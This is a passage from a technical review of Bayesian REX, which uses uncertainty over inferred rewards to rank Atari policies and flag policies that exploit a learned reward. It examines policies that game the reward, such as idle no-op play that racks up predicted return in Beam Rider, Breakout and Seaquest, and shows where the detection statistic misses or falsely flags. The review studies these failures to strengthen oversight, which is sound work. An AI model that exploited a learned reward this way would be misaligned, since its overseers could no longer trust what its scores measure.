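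*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) shows that the error in a quantile depends on both how fast the chain converges and how long it runs. The usual remedy is to set N to the *effective sample size*, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) reports that chains often estimate tail quantiles less efficiently than means or medians, and proposes a separate effective sample size for the 5% and 95% quantiles. To calculate it, one replaces each return in the chain with a 1 if it is below the estimated quantile and a 0 otherwise, then measures how long the runs of 1s and 0s last.

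If 1,000 stored samples are equivalent to 100 independent ones, the formula gives the 99th loss out of 100, which is the second-lowest return. With 80 effective samples, roughly what the slowest-mixing directions in the Atari chains might provide, the exact count allows only the lowest return as a 95% bound. With fewer than 59, even the lowest return can't serve as a 95% bound, because the chance that every draw misses the bottom 5% is greater than 5%.

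The effective sample size also differs between policies, since the chain may explore the weights that matter to one policy quickly and those that matter to another slowly. It should therefore be calculated from each policy's returns, not judged from a healthy-looking plot of a few weights. Keeping only every 20th sample, as both the Atari and grid experiments did, saves storage and reduces the correlation between neighbouring samples, but adds no information.

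None of this accounts for the posterior itself being wrong. Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random 9×9 grids with known true rewards. With up to nine demonstrations, the 0.95 bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of cases on average. It was also far tighter than earlier guarantees. With one demonstration it averaged 0.94, compared with 142.59 for the best older bound, which would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

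These results assumed the right features and a sensible β. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the researchers set β to 50, the bound was often too low. Setting β above 1 and up to 10 kept the bound accurate, which agrees with the earlier advice to guess low. Trinh and colleagues found some tolerance for bad data in a related task, where a robot decides when it has seen enough demonstrations. The robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

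### Ranking three drivers from one demonstration

Brown and Niekum also used their bound to rank policies in a highway simulator. The car travels faster than the traffic and can stay in its lane or move left or right. The road has three lanes with an off-road strip on each side. The reward is a weighted sum of six yes-or-no features, one for each of these five positions and one for collisions.

The learner was given one 100-step demonstration, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. The learner then had to rank three policies. *Right-safe* avoids collisions and prefers the right lane. *On-road* stays on the highway but changes lanes at random and ignores other cars. *Nasty* stays on the highway and tries to hit other cars.

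For comparison, the researchers calculated a worst-case bound that uses feature counts and ignores the posterior. It finds the feature whose count differs most from the demonstration's count and assumes that the whole reward depends on that feature:

$$\max_{\|w\|_1=1} w^\top(\hat\mu_{\text{demo}}-\mu_\pi) = \|\hat\mu_{\text{demo}}-\mu_\pi\|_\infty$$

| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound on loss | Worst-case feature bound |
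|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

A smaller bound indicates a better policy. The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly, while the worst-case bound ranks the only safe driver last and the random one first.

The worst-case bound fails because of the lane counts. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, the counts for the five positions add up to about 10. The demonstrator split its time among three lanes, so each has a count of about 3, while right-safe has most of its 10 in one lane. Collisions are rarer, so even a driver who seeks them out differs less from the demonstrator on that feature. Right-safe would do terribly under a reward that only penalized driving in the right lane, but the posterior gives such a reward very little weight because the demonstrator kept driving there.

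This is good evidence that the posterior helps with ranking, though on an easy case. The designers supplied a collision feature, so the learner only had to find the sign and rough size of its weight. The gap between right-safe and on-road is modest for two policies that differ by almost 14 collisions, and the published averages over 20 runs have no error bars. All three policies came from hand-written rewards rather than from training on an inferred reward, so the test doesn't show whether the bound would catch a policy that exploits an inferred reward.

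The driving test bounds a policy's loss, whereas Bayesian REX bounds its return, and the two can give different results. A reward that penalises every step gives all policies a low return, but gives a policy a high loss only if some other policy would have done better. Loss is therefore the fairer measure, but calculating it requires solving the task for every sampled reward.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) offers a substitute that takes less computation: subtract the demonstrator's return under the same reward, which requires only the difference between two sets of feature counts. In one of the paper's grids, the demonstrator walked only on white cells, and the penalty for red cells was uncertain. The policy with the best pessimistic return took a shortcut through one red cell, since white cells might carry a penalty too. The policy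 with the best pessimistic advantage over the demonstrator avoided red cells altogether. Subtracting the demonstrator's return thus makes the check more likely to mark down anything the demonstrator didn't do, which is a drawback when the aim is to recognise play that is better than the demonstrations.

### A miss and a false alarm

In the shooting game, removing just the reward that penalises time makes the check fail. The probabilities of the other two rewards are rescaled to two thirds and one third. Honest play then has a mean of 14 and a 5% quantile of 12, while stalling has a mean of 40 and a 5% quantile of 20. Stalling is higher on both, so the check doesn't flag it, even though it never scores a hit.

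A reward can be absent from the samples because the chain did not reach it, the encoder lacks a feature the reward depends on, or the prior excludes it. The prior in Bayesian REX does exclude some rewards.

We can construct a false alarm by restoring the deleted reward and adding a third feature that no demonstration contains, such as hitting a bonus ship that appears only late in the game. The rankings then provide no evidence about the feature's weight. Its weight might be 1 in the reward that gives 0.05 per step, 0 in the one that gives 0.02, and −2 in the one that penalises time. A strong policy survives for 600 steps, scores 60 hits and collects 40 units of the new feature. The policy's returns under the three rewards are 130, 72 and −50, with a mean of 94.6 and a 5% quantile of −50.

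Its true score is 60, six times that of honest play. Yet its quantile is exactly the same as the stalling policy's, so no cut-off on the quantile can flag one and pass the other. (Normalising the weights, which now differ in length, changes both quantiles to −22.4 and leaves the tie in place.)

A researcher could use the feature counts to split a low return into its parts and see what kind of extra evidence to look for. Under the time-penalising reward, the stalling policy loses 50 points for time, which is plentiful in the demonstrations. The strong policy gains 60 points for hits, loses 30 for time and loses 80 on a feature that never appears in the demonstrations. This analysis is harder with 64 learned features that have no names.

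### Would another statistic do better?

The most cautious choice is to score a policy by its lowest return over all the sampled rewards. However, a single unusual reward can determine this score, and the score keeps falling as the researcher collects more samples. The lowest of 20 independent draws is typically near the 5% quantile, while the lowest of 9,750 is typically near the 0.01% quantile.

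The 5% quantile avoids this, but it ignores how bad the returns below it are. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) puts the distinction in terms of failures: a quantile limits how often they happen and gives no information about how severe they are. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, does take severity into account, because it is the average return over the worst 5% of the posterior. *RCSP* (2026), which describes a planner for robots moving among obstacles, uses CVaR as a compromise: widening the 5% to the whole sample gives the mean, and narrowing it to a single sample gives the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik use a form that works directly on samples:

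$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%} = \max_\sigma\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{0.05}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\,\sigma - V_i)\Big)$$

The maximum occurs when σ is the 5% quantile. The formula then subtracts the average amount by which the worst returns fall below it.

The difference matters when a damaging reward has a probability just under 5%. In the shooting game with its original two features, suppose the time-penalising reward has a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.1, with the other two scaled up to match. The stalling policy's 5% quantile rises from −50 to 20, above honest play's 12, so a researcher who ranks by the quantile alone would miss the exploit. The stalling policy's CVaR rises only to −36, still below honest play's 6.4. A researcher who calculates both can see the problem from the gap between the stalling policy's quantile and its CVaR.

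CVaR also behaves better than the quantile when policies are combined. Suppose two policies each return 10, except under one damaging reward, where they return −100. The damaging reward is different for each policy and has a probability of 4%. Both policies have a 5% quantile of 10 and a CVaR of −78. Tossing a coin before each game to choose between them gives an expected return of −45 under either damaging reward, and these two rewards together make up 8% of the posterior. The quantile falls from 10 to −45, which makes the mixture look dangerous although neither policy did. The CVaR rises from −78 to −45, which is sensible because the mixture halves the damage in each bad case.

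CVaR is also preferable to a quantile for training policies because it is easier to optimise. Finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general, but a standard linear program can find the policy with the best CVaR on small problems. Brown, Niekum and Petrik maximise a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. They tested this method on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts, using 2,000 sampled rewards. The policy with the best mean never replaced any parts. Giving some weight to the worst 1% of rewards produced policies that sometimes replaced parts, which improved the bad cases a lot and lowered the mean only slightly.

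A penalty on variance is another common choice. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives it, along with the mean and the lowest sample, from a single formula. The derivation imagines an opponent who can replace the posterior P with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays a cost that grows with the difference between them (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence):

$$\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[V] + c\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\} = -c\,\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/c}\big]$$

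The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by e^(−V/c), up to normalisation, and so shifts weight towards rewards under which the policy does badly. With c at 20, the time-penalising reward goes from 10% of the posterior to 88% when the stalling policy is under review. If c is very large, changing the posterior costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As c approaches zero, it gives the lowest return in the sample. In between, the first two terms of its series expansion are

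$$\text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2c}$$

This is exact if the returns follow a normal distribution, but otherwise it can be badly wrong. In the paper's example, eight of ten reward models score an answer highly and two score it low. If c is small enough, the variance penalty gives the answer a value below the lowest of the ten scores, which no reweighting of those scores could produce. The paper suggests CVaR for distributions with heavy tails but doesn't derive it from the formula.

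Here is how the statistics treat the three policies in the shooting game, with the bonus feature included.

| Statistic | Honest | Stalling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Mean | 13.1 | 31.0 | 94.6 |
| 5% quantile, 5% CVaR or lowest return | 5 | −50 | −50 |
| 20% CVaR | 8.5 | −15 | 11 |
| Half mean, half 5% CVaR | 9.1 | −9.5 | 22.3 |
| Exact formula, c = 20 | 12.9 | −6.4 | −4.1 |
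| Variance penalty, c = 20 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 19.7 |
| Variance penalty, c = 5 | 12.2 | −59.9 | −205.0 |

The 20% CVaR, the half-and-half average and the milder variance penalty all get the order right here, but all three put the strong policy last if the bonus feature's worst weight is −5 instead of −2. A researcher without the true scores cannot tell which case applies. The milder variance penalty also succeeds only because of the approximation, since the exact formula with the same c puts the strong policy below honest play.

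The variance penalty also wrongly counts unexpectedly high returns against a policy. If the penalty is large enough, a policy can rank below one that does worse under every sampled reward, which never happens with the quantile or CVaR. A penalty that large would happen to catch the stalling policy in the example of a miss, where both remaining rewards favour stalling, but it would just as easily reject a real improvement.

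The 5% quantile is a reasonable default for ranking policies, but CVaR is better and takes almost no extra computation once the returns are in a list. Both depend on the tail of the posterior, where the fast approximation in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was weakest.

All of these statistics are unreliable when computed from very few samples. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K samples as √(2/(K−1)), which is about 71% for five samples, a typical number when researchers train several reward models instead of running a sampler. Five independent draws also have a 77% chance of including nothing from the lowest 5% of the posterior. In the shooting game, five draws would miss the time-penalising reward 59% of the time, and the stalling policy would then pass.

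## Checking the ranking against true game scores

To check the mean return and the 5% quantile return directly, we can use each statistic to rank some policies that are playing normally, then compare that ranking with the order of their hidden game scores.

### Five games and four checkpoints

Brown and colleagues checked the ranking against true game scores for five games. For each game, the sampler learned from 12 demonstrations made for the earlier T-REX experiments. A program produced these demonstrations by playing one full game at regular intervals while it trained on the true score.

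| Game | What earns points | Demonstrations, average / best | Hidden from the learner, besides score and lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Shooting enemy ships | 686 / 1,332 | Sector number, enemy ships left |
| Breakout | Breaking bricks | 14.5 / 32 | Nothing more |
| Enduro | Overtaking cars (being overtaken loses a point) | 39.8 / 84 | Bottom half of the dashboard, with the race position |
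| Seaquest | Shooting enemies and rescuing divers from a submarine | 373 / 600 | Divers found, oxygen meter |
| Space Invaders | Shooting rows of aliens | 333 / 600 | Nothing more |

The test would be circular if the learner could read the score. In the T-REX work, Brown and colleagues masked the score because a network might learn to recognise its number of digits. The true score therefore affects the sampler only through the ranking of the 12 games.

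Checkpoint policies A to D come from the same training algorithm, again learning from the true score, after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 updates. In Enduro the policy scores nothing for the first 3,000 updates, so the checkpoints there are at 3,125, 3,425, 3,900 and 4,875. Eight of the twenty policies average more than the best demonstration, so the test involves some extrapolation. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders the demonstrations come from roughly the first 600 updates of the same kind of training, so C and D continue an improvement that the sampler's demonstrations already show.

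### Counting the pairs

These are the results, with each policy's figures averaged over 100 games.

| Game | Policy | Mean return | 5% quantile return | True score | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| | B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| | C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Breakout | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 203 |
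| | B | 6.3 | 3.7 | 15.8 | 608 |
| | C | 10.6 | 5.8 | 27.7 | 849 |
| | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1,021 |
| Enduro | A | 324.7 | 48.2 | 7.3 | 3,322 |
| | B | 328.9 | 52.0 | 26.0 | 3,322 |
| | C | 424.5 | 135.8 | 145.0 | 3,389 |
| | D | 526.2 | 192.9 | 199.8 | 3,888 |
| Seaquest | A | 24.3 | 10.8 | 338.6 | 1,078 |
| | B | 53.6 | 24.1 | 827.2 | 2,214 |
| | C | 56.0 | 25.4 | 872.2 | 2,249 |
| | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 | 2,265 |
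| Space Invaders | A | 45.1 | 20.6 | 195.3 | 550 |
| | B | 108.9 | 48.7 | 436.0 | 726 |
| | C | 148.7 | 63.6 | 575.2 | 871 |
| | D | 150.5 | 63.8 | 598.2 | 848 |

Four policies make six pairs per game, so the five games give 30 pairs. The counts here come from comparing Brown and colleagues' averages pair by pair, since they don't count how many pairs each statistic ranks correctly.

The 5% quantile return and the mean return, both computed from thousands of sampled rewards, each order 29 of the 30 pairs correctly. They make the same mistake, putting C above D in Seaquest, where the true scores differ by less than 2%. Episode length alone does almost as well, ordering 28 pairs correctly, with one tie (A and B in Enduro) and one error (C and D in Space Invaders). A difference of one pair isn't meaningful here, because there are only five games and the six pairs within each game depend on each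 other.

The sampled rewards rank ordinary policies well, but using only the mean reward gives the same ranking. The test therefore does not show that uncertainty about the reward adds anything for such policies.

There is a simple reason the two statistics can agree so closely. Suppose the policies differ mainly in how much they accumulate of the same mixture of features, so that each policy's feature counts are a multiple of one common vector u:

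$$\Phi_\pi = c_\pi u \quad\Rightarrow\quad W\Phi_\pi = c_\pi\,Wu$$

The return under every sampled reward is then multiplied by the same number c, and so are the mean and the quantile. As long as both are positive, they rank the policies identically. Seaquest is close to this case, since the quantile is between 44% and 45% of the mean for all four policies. In Space Invaders it is between 42% and 46%. The quantile can change a ranking only when the policies' returns differ by more than a common factor, which is mostly not the case for successive checkpoints of one training run.

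Cruder methods can also rank policies correctly. Brown and colleagues tried *dropout*, which gets a range of predictions from one network by switching off random halves of its last layer. They note that it is not a principled approximation to a posterior, but it ordered all 30 pairs correctly by both the mean and the quantile. The group of five separately trained T-REX networks did much worse, ordering 22 pairs correctly by the mean and 14 by the quantile, although that quantile also includes chance variation between games.

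The test also does not show whether the 5% quantile is a valid lower bound, so the 95% confidence attached to the bound is untested on Atari. In Beam Rider, D has a quantile of 31.5 and a true score of 2,586.7, but the two numbers are in different units, and nobody knows how to convert one to the other. Brown and Niekum made this point in the 2019 workshop version, where they recommended using the predictions mainly to compare policies with each other.

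### Playing badly on purpose

One of the researchers also played Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders in several styles, some of them deliberately useless. This test is harder in one way, because the recordings differ in style as well as skill, but it is also noisier, because each style has only one recording.

| Game | Style | Mean return | 5% quantile return | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
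| Beam Rider | Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| | Bad: tries but plays poorly | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| | Adversarial: moves and fires, tries not to hit anything | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| | Pessimal: never fires, seeks out enemy bullets | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enduro | Good | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| | Periodic: overtakes, then slows and lets cars past | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| | Neutral: stays beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
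| | Ram: drives fast into other cars | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

Both statistics rank the recordings correctly in both games. Every Beam Rider recording lasts 1,000 steps and every Enduro recording lasts 3,325, so episode length can't explain the rankings. These results are therefore better evidence than the checkpoint results that the sampled rewards depend on how someone plays. In Beam Rider, the rewards even distinguish real shooting from the adversarial player's imitation of it.

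Uncertainty again has no effect on the ranking. In Enduro, the mean is 351 to 363 above the quantile for all four styles, so using the quantile subtracts about the same number from each.

The Enduro ranking looks worse when the human games are compared with the checkpoints, a comparison Brown and colleagues don't make. The good human game earned 177 points, while checkpoint A averages 7.3 over episodes of almost the same length. Yet the human game has a lower predicted mean return (246.7 against 324.7) and a lower quantile (−113.2 against 48.2). If both sets of predictions come from the same sampled rewards, as they seem to, the ranking works among one person's games and among one program's checkpoints but fails between the two. Perhaps the person's driving produces screens unlike any in the demonstrations, which all came from a program. The same problem could affect any choice between policies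 from different sources.

In Space Invaders the recordings have different lengths, and the ranking goes wrong.

| Style | Steps | True score | Mean, whole game | Quantile, whole game | Mean, first 600 steps | Quantile, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,225 | 515 | 198.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
| Every other: shoots only two columns of aliens | 728 | 315 | 56.2 | 25.9 | 34.6 | 15.0 |
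| Hold 'n fire: fires rapidly, never dodges | 638 | 210 | 44.3 | 18.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 |
| Shoot shelters: fires at its own cover | 712 | 80 | 47.0 | 20.6 | 33.0 | 13.3 |
| Flee: dodges, never hits an alien | 722 | 0 | 45.1 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 11.9 |
| Hide: stays behind a shelter | 938 | 0 | 83.0 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 13.8 |
| Miss: fires but avoids hitting aliens | 867 | 0 | 66.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 11.3 |
| Pessimal: seeks out enemy bullets | 266 | 0 | 0.5 | −13.2 | – | – |

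Over whole games, "hide" and "miss" rank second and third, above two policies that shoot aliens, even though neither scores a point. Ranking by quantile gives the same order as ranking by episode length, except that "flee" and "shoot shelters" are swapped. Using a pessimistic quantile doesn't help, since the quantile for "hide" is more than twice that for "hold 'n fire".

Brown and colleagues then scored only the first 600 steps of each recording. The three players who mainly shoot aliens now take the top three places. The pessimal player had died by step 600, but the other seven lasted that long. Among those seven, 18 pairs have different true scores. The quantile orders 16 of these pairs correctly, up from 10, and the mean orders 17 correctly. One of the remaining errors may only reflect the use of whole-game scores as the true scores. "Hold 'n fire" ranks above "every other" despite a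 lower true score, but "every other" had another 128 steps in which to earn points.

### Why longer games look better

Add a constant c to the reward for every step. The return of a game with T steps becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(s_t)+c\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t)+cT$$

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the gap between two games' returns by c times the difference in their lengths, so even a small constant can decide the comparison when the lengths differ. Over the first 600 steps, "hold 'n fire" leads "hide" by 8.5 in mean return, but "hide" survives 300 steps longer. An extra 0.03 per step would erase that lead.

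The constant can matter even more when someone trains a policy. In a maze where every step loses 1 point, the best policy heads straight for the exit. Adding 2 points per step makes each step worth 1 point, so the best policy never leaves. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a related result in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They consider the usual model of preferences, in which people compare the total rewards of two equally long clips. When episodes can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons of this kind are not guaranteed to identify a reward with the right optimal policies.

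In most games, the encoder in Bayesian REX learns its ranking task from snippets of equal length, so that task gives no information about the constant. The sampler compares whole games, which do give some information. But in games where the better demonstrations also last longer, as they probably do in Breakout, the rankings make rewards for survival more probable.

A constant reward per step doesn't fully explain the Space Invaders result. "Hide" collects 32.4 in its first 600 steps and another 50.6 in its last 338, nearly three times as much per step, while still hitting nothing. The sampled rewards are evidently higher for later screens. One likely cause is a rule for choosing snippets that Bayesian REX copies from T-REX, under which the snippet from the better game never starts earlier than the one from the worse game. Brown and colleagues adopted this rule partly because it encourages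 rewards that rise as the game progresses. A network can produce such rewards by recognising that a screen is late in the game. In Pong, their learned reward ended up higher for long games without a significant win or loss.

This limits what one can learn by dividing each return by the episode length. For the checkpoints, the mean return per step still ranks 29 of the 30 pairs correctly, which suggests that the rewards depend on more than the number of steps. But a reward that grows with time also gives longer games a higher average per step. Cutting every game to the same number of steps is a cleaner control, but it ignores everything after the cut, including any disaster just after it, and discards useful information in games where lasting longer is part of playing well.

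Other imitation methods have run into the same problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can end the episode or keep going, and each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method biased toward long episodes looks excellent on the first task and terrible on the second. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that when a popular imitation method used only positive rewards, agents failed to learn the task in every environment tested, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. With only negative rewards, agents tended to end episodes early in environments that had more than one way to end them.

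Christiano and colleagues avoided the issue in their Atari experiments by hiding lost lives and episode endings from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous game. When an episode ends reveals information about the task. The checkpoint test leaves that information in, and Brown and colleagues noticed the strong correlation between episode length and score, which led them to test the do-nothing (no-op) policy.

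### The same test with a different encoder

In the 2019 workshop version, Brown and Niekum ran the check with the same demonstrations and checkpoint schedule. But they trained the encoder on the ranking task alone, scaled the weights differently, put no condition on the worst demonstration's return, and estimated feature counts from 30 games per policy.

For checkpoints A to D, the mean return orders 27 of the 30 pairs correctly and the quantile orders 25 correctly, with one tie. Episode length again orders 28 correctly, which this time is more than either. The researchers also evaluated the policies they had trained on the average sampled reward and on the most probable one. Including these gives six policies and 15 pairs per game.

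| Game (2019 version) | Mean return | 5% quantile return | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Enduro | 14 | 6 | 14, one tie |
| Seaquest | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | 13 | 13, one tie | 13 |

In Beam Rider, all three columns contain the same five errors, because both statistics rank the six policies exactly by game length. In one of these errors, described earlier, the mean-reward policy outranked the much better checkpoint D. The mean-reward policy's games last 8,228 steps on average, against 2,963 for D. In Seaquest, the MAP-reward policy scores 571 points and still outranks B, C and D, which all score over 800.

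On Enduro, the ranking fails in the opposite direction. The best of the six policies has the lowest quantile, and using quantiles to pick the better policy in each pair is less accurate than tossing a coin.

| Enduro policy (2019 version) | True score | Episode length | Mean return | 5% quantile return | Gap per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.7 | 3,322 | −12.0 | −163.0 | 0.045 |
| B | 25.8 | 3,322 | −12.9 | −163.9 | 0.045 |
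| C | 149.2 | 3,544 | 35.3 | −127.9 | 0.046 |
| D | 215.6 | 4,099 | 56.7 | −132.8 | 0.046 |
| Mean-reward | 450.1 | 6,761 | 164.1 | −156.0 | 0.047 |
| MAP-reward | 569.7 | 8,092 | 208.6 | −176.5 | 0.048 |

The last column divides the gap between the mean and the quantile by the episode length, and it hardly varies. The quantile is therefore roughly the mean minus 0.046 per step. Under the posterior, it is uncertain whether a typical step of driving is worth anything, and that uncertainty adds up over a long race. In Enduro, a long race is a sign of success, because a driver who overtakes enough cars gets to keep going. The MAP-reward policy therefore had the largest deduction because it drove best.

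The 2020 version has a similar penalty, 0.083 to 0.086 per step for the four checkpoints, but the mean now rises fast enough to offset it. Between C and D, the mean rises by 102 and the gap by 45, so D has the higher quantile. In the 2019 version, the mean rose by 21 and the gap by 26, so D's quantile was lower than C's.

The ranking therefore depends on choices that the demonstrations do not settle. The new encoder may not account for all of the improvement, because the prior and the scaling of the weights also changed. In Enduro, the new prior excludes many of the rewards that penalise long races. Nobody has repeated the ranking test while changing the encoder, prior and scaling one at a time.

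Without true scores, a researcher can't tell whether an encoder is more like the 2019 one or the 2020 one. Training a second encoder on different tasks and ranking the policies again would at least show whether the order depends on the choice of tasks.

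## Testing the flag on policies that exploit the reward

The mean return and the 5% quantile return tend to rank successive checkpoints of one training run similarly, but they rank the no-op policy very differently. In Beam Rider, this policy never moves or fires, and the ship survives until the Atari emulator times out after 99,994 steps, with a true score of 0. Brown and colleagues found that its mean return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for checkpoint D, which has a true score of about 2,587. Ranking by the mean would therefore favor the policy that does nothing. The no-op policy's 5% quantile return was −1,557.1, far below even checkpoint A's 7.9.

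Much of that large negative number comes from the length of the no-op game, which lasts 34 times as long as D's. If the predicted return accumulates at a steady rate, as seems likely when the ship never acts, the first 2,965 steps would have a mean of about 3 and a quantile of about −46. Both are lower than every checkpoint's, so either statistic would have ranked no-op last if the games had been equally long. The mean ranks no-op too high because an average reward of 0.001 per step adds up over 100,000 steps.

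The sampled rewards vary more for idling than for playing. The gap between the mean and the quantile is 0.017 per step for no-op and between 0.007 and 0.009 for the four checkpoints, so the pessimistic statistic penalizes each step of idling more, as intended.

### Doing nothing in five games

The no-op policy scores 0 in every game. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the four checkpoints.

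| Game | No-op length | No-op mean | Checkpoint means | No-op quantile | Checkpoint quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | 17.1 to 57.6 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 to 31.5 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.5 to 13.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 6.2 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | 324.7 to 526.2 | −31.7 | 48.2 to 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 24.3 to 56.0 | 842.5 | 10.8 to 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 45.1 to 150.5 | 3.8 | 20.6 to 63.8 |

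No-op has a higher mean than every checkpoint in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest. Its quantile is the lowest in Beam Rider, just above checkpoint A's in Breakout, and far above all four checkpoints' in Seaquest.

Both statistics rank the no-op policy last in Enduro and Space Invaders, where doing nothing doesn't prolong the game. The Enduro car creeps along the track and loses the race, and in Space Invaders a laser soon hits the player. The captions to both tables describe the no-op mean as high, but it is the lowest mean in each. No-op does badly under both the inferred and the true reward in these two games, so it isn't reward hacking. It is therefore a real exploit in three of the five games, and the quantile ranks it below the checkpoints in only one of those three.

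The Breakout result also depends on when the recording stops. Brown and colleagues list the no-op game as 7,000 steps in their main table but as 99,994 steps in two appendix tables. The screen should hardly change while the ball sits unreleased, so the return under each sampled reward should grow roughly in proportion to time. After 99,994 steps the quantile would then be about 14 instead of 1.0, well above checkpoint D's 6.2. After 3,000 steps it would be about 0.4, just below checkpoint A's. Because the quantile is slightly positive, a longer exploit looks safer here, whereas stalling for longer made the exploit easier to detect in the invented shooting game, where the quantile was negative.

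Seaquest is the clearest failure. The average sampled reward pays 0.0247 per step for idling and between 0.0225 and 0.0249 per step for the checkpoints' play. It is almost purely a reward for staying alive. The quantile can't correct this, because 95% of the sampled rewards pay at least 0.008 per step for doing nothing. (Adding one ranked recording of the no-op policy to the demonstrations reversed the result.)

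### The best Breakout player gets the worst quantile

Brown and colleagues also ran the check on a Breakout policy they had trained on the most probable sampled reward. This MAP-reward policy averages 401 points, more than twelve times the best demonstration's 32. It has the highest mean return in the table, 98.2, but by far the lowest 5% quantile return, −370.2.

The flag on the Breakout policy with a quantile of −370.2 is a false alarm. Like the Beam Rider no-op policy, this policy has a mean above every checkpoint's and a quantile far below. No cut-off on the Breakout quantile can separate it from the no-op policy, which is much worse but has a quantile of 1.0, because any cut-off that flags no-op also flags the better policy.

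Brown and colleagues think this is probably because no ranked game reached the top layers of bricks, so some plausible rewards still penalize the player for those bricks.

The algebra shows why this can happen to any strong policy. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the sampled weights, and write the policy's feature counts as its episode length T times its average features per step, φ̄. The standard deviation of its predicted return is then

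$$\text{sd}(V) = \sqrt{\Phi_\pi^\top \Sigma\, \Phi_\pi} = T\,\sqrt{\bar\phi^\top \Sigma\, \bar\phi}$$

The first factor is how long the policy plays. The second is large when the policy's typical screens lie in directions that the rankings leave uncertain. The formula does not include the true reward, and reversing the sign of every feature would not change the result. Posterior spread therefore measures how long a policy plays and how unfamiliar its behaviour is, which is only indirectly related to whether the policy is good.

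Dividing by episode length separates the two factors. This table's last column uses the gap between mean and quantile as a rough measure of spread.

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean per step | Gap per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.0074 | 0.0049 |
| B | 15.8 | 0.0104 | 0.0043 |
| C | 27.7 | 0.0125 | 0.0057 |
| D | 41.2 | 0.0136 | 0.0075 |
| No-op | 0 | 0.0059 | 0.0057 |
| MAP-reward | 401.0 | 0.0112 | 0.0533 |

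Per step, doing nothing is no more uncertain than ordinary play, perhaps because a screen with a full wall and a still paddle resembles the opening of every demonstration. The MAP-reward policy's gap is 7 to 12 times as wide as the checkpoints'. On this evidence, the spread correctly identified the new policy, which was the good one.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) later applied a method with the same structure to language models and got a very similar result. They learned which of two text completions is preferable, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood and a distribution over linear weights on frozen features. The variance of the reward correlated at 0.989 with an output's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which is its distance from the average training example, scaled by how much the examples vary. They take this to confirm that the variance flags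 inputs where the inferred reward can't be trusted.

The model's form makes a strong correlation between the reward's variance and distance from the training data almost inevitable. Bou and colleagues standardise the features, so the average training example is at zero, and they approximate the posterior with independent normal distributions. The variance of the reward is then a weighted sum of squared features, which is itself a kind of squared distance from the training data. The correlation would therefore be just as high if the unfamiliar outputs were excellent.

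Brown and Niekum's 2019 version of Bayesian REX used the same twelve Breakout demonstrations and ranked both policies correctly. Its MAP-reward policy scored 419.7 and had a quantile of +75.7, higher than any checkpoint's. Its no-op policy had a very high mean of 6,256.2, but its quantile of −134.9 was well below checkpoint A's −1.7. The 2020 version ranks both policies incorrectly, even though it ranks ordinary checkpoints better across the five games.

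The two MAP-reward policies differ because each learned from its own version's reward, and the 2019 one keeps the ball in play for nearly 30,000 steps. But they are equally good at Breakout. The flag, like the ranking of the Enduro policies, evidently depends on the encoder, the prior or the scaling of the weights.

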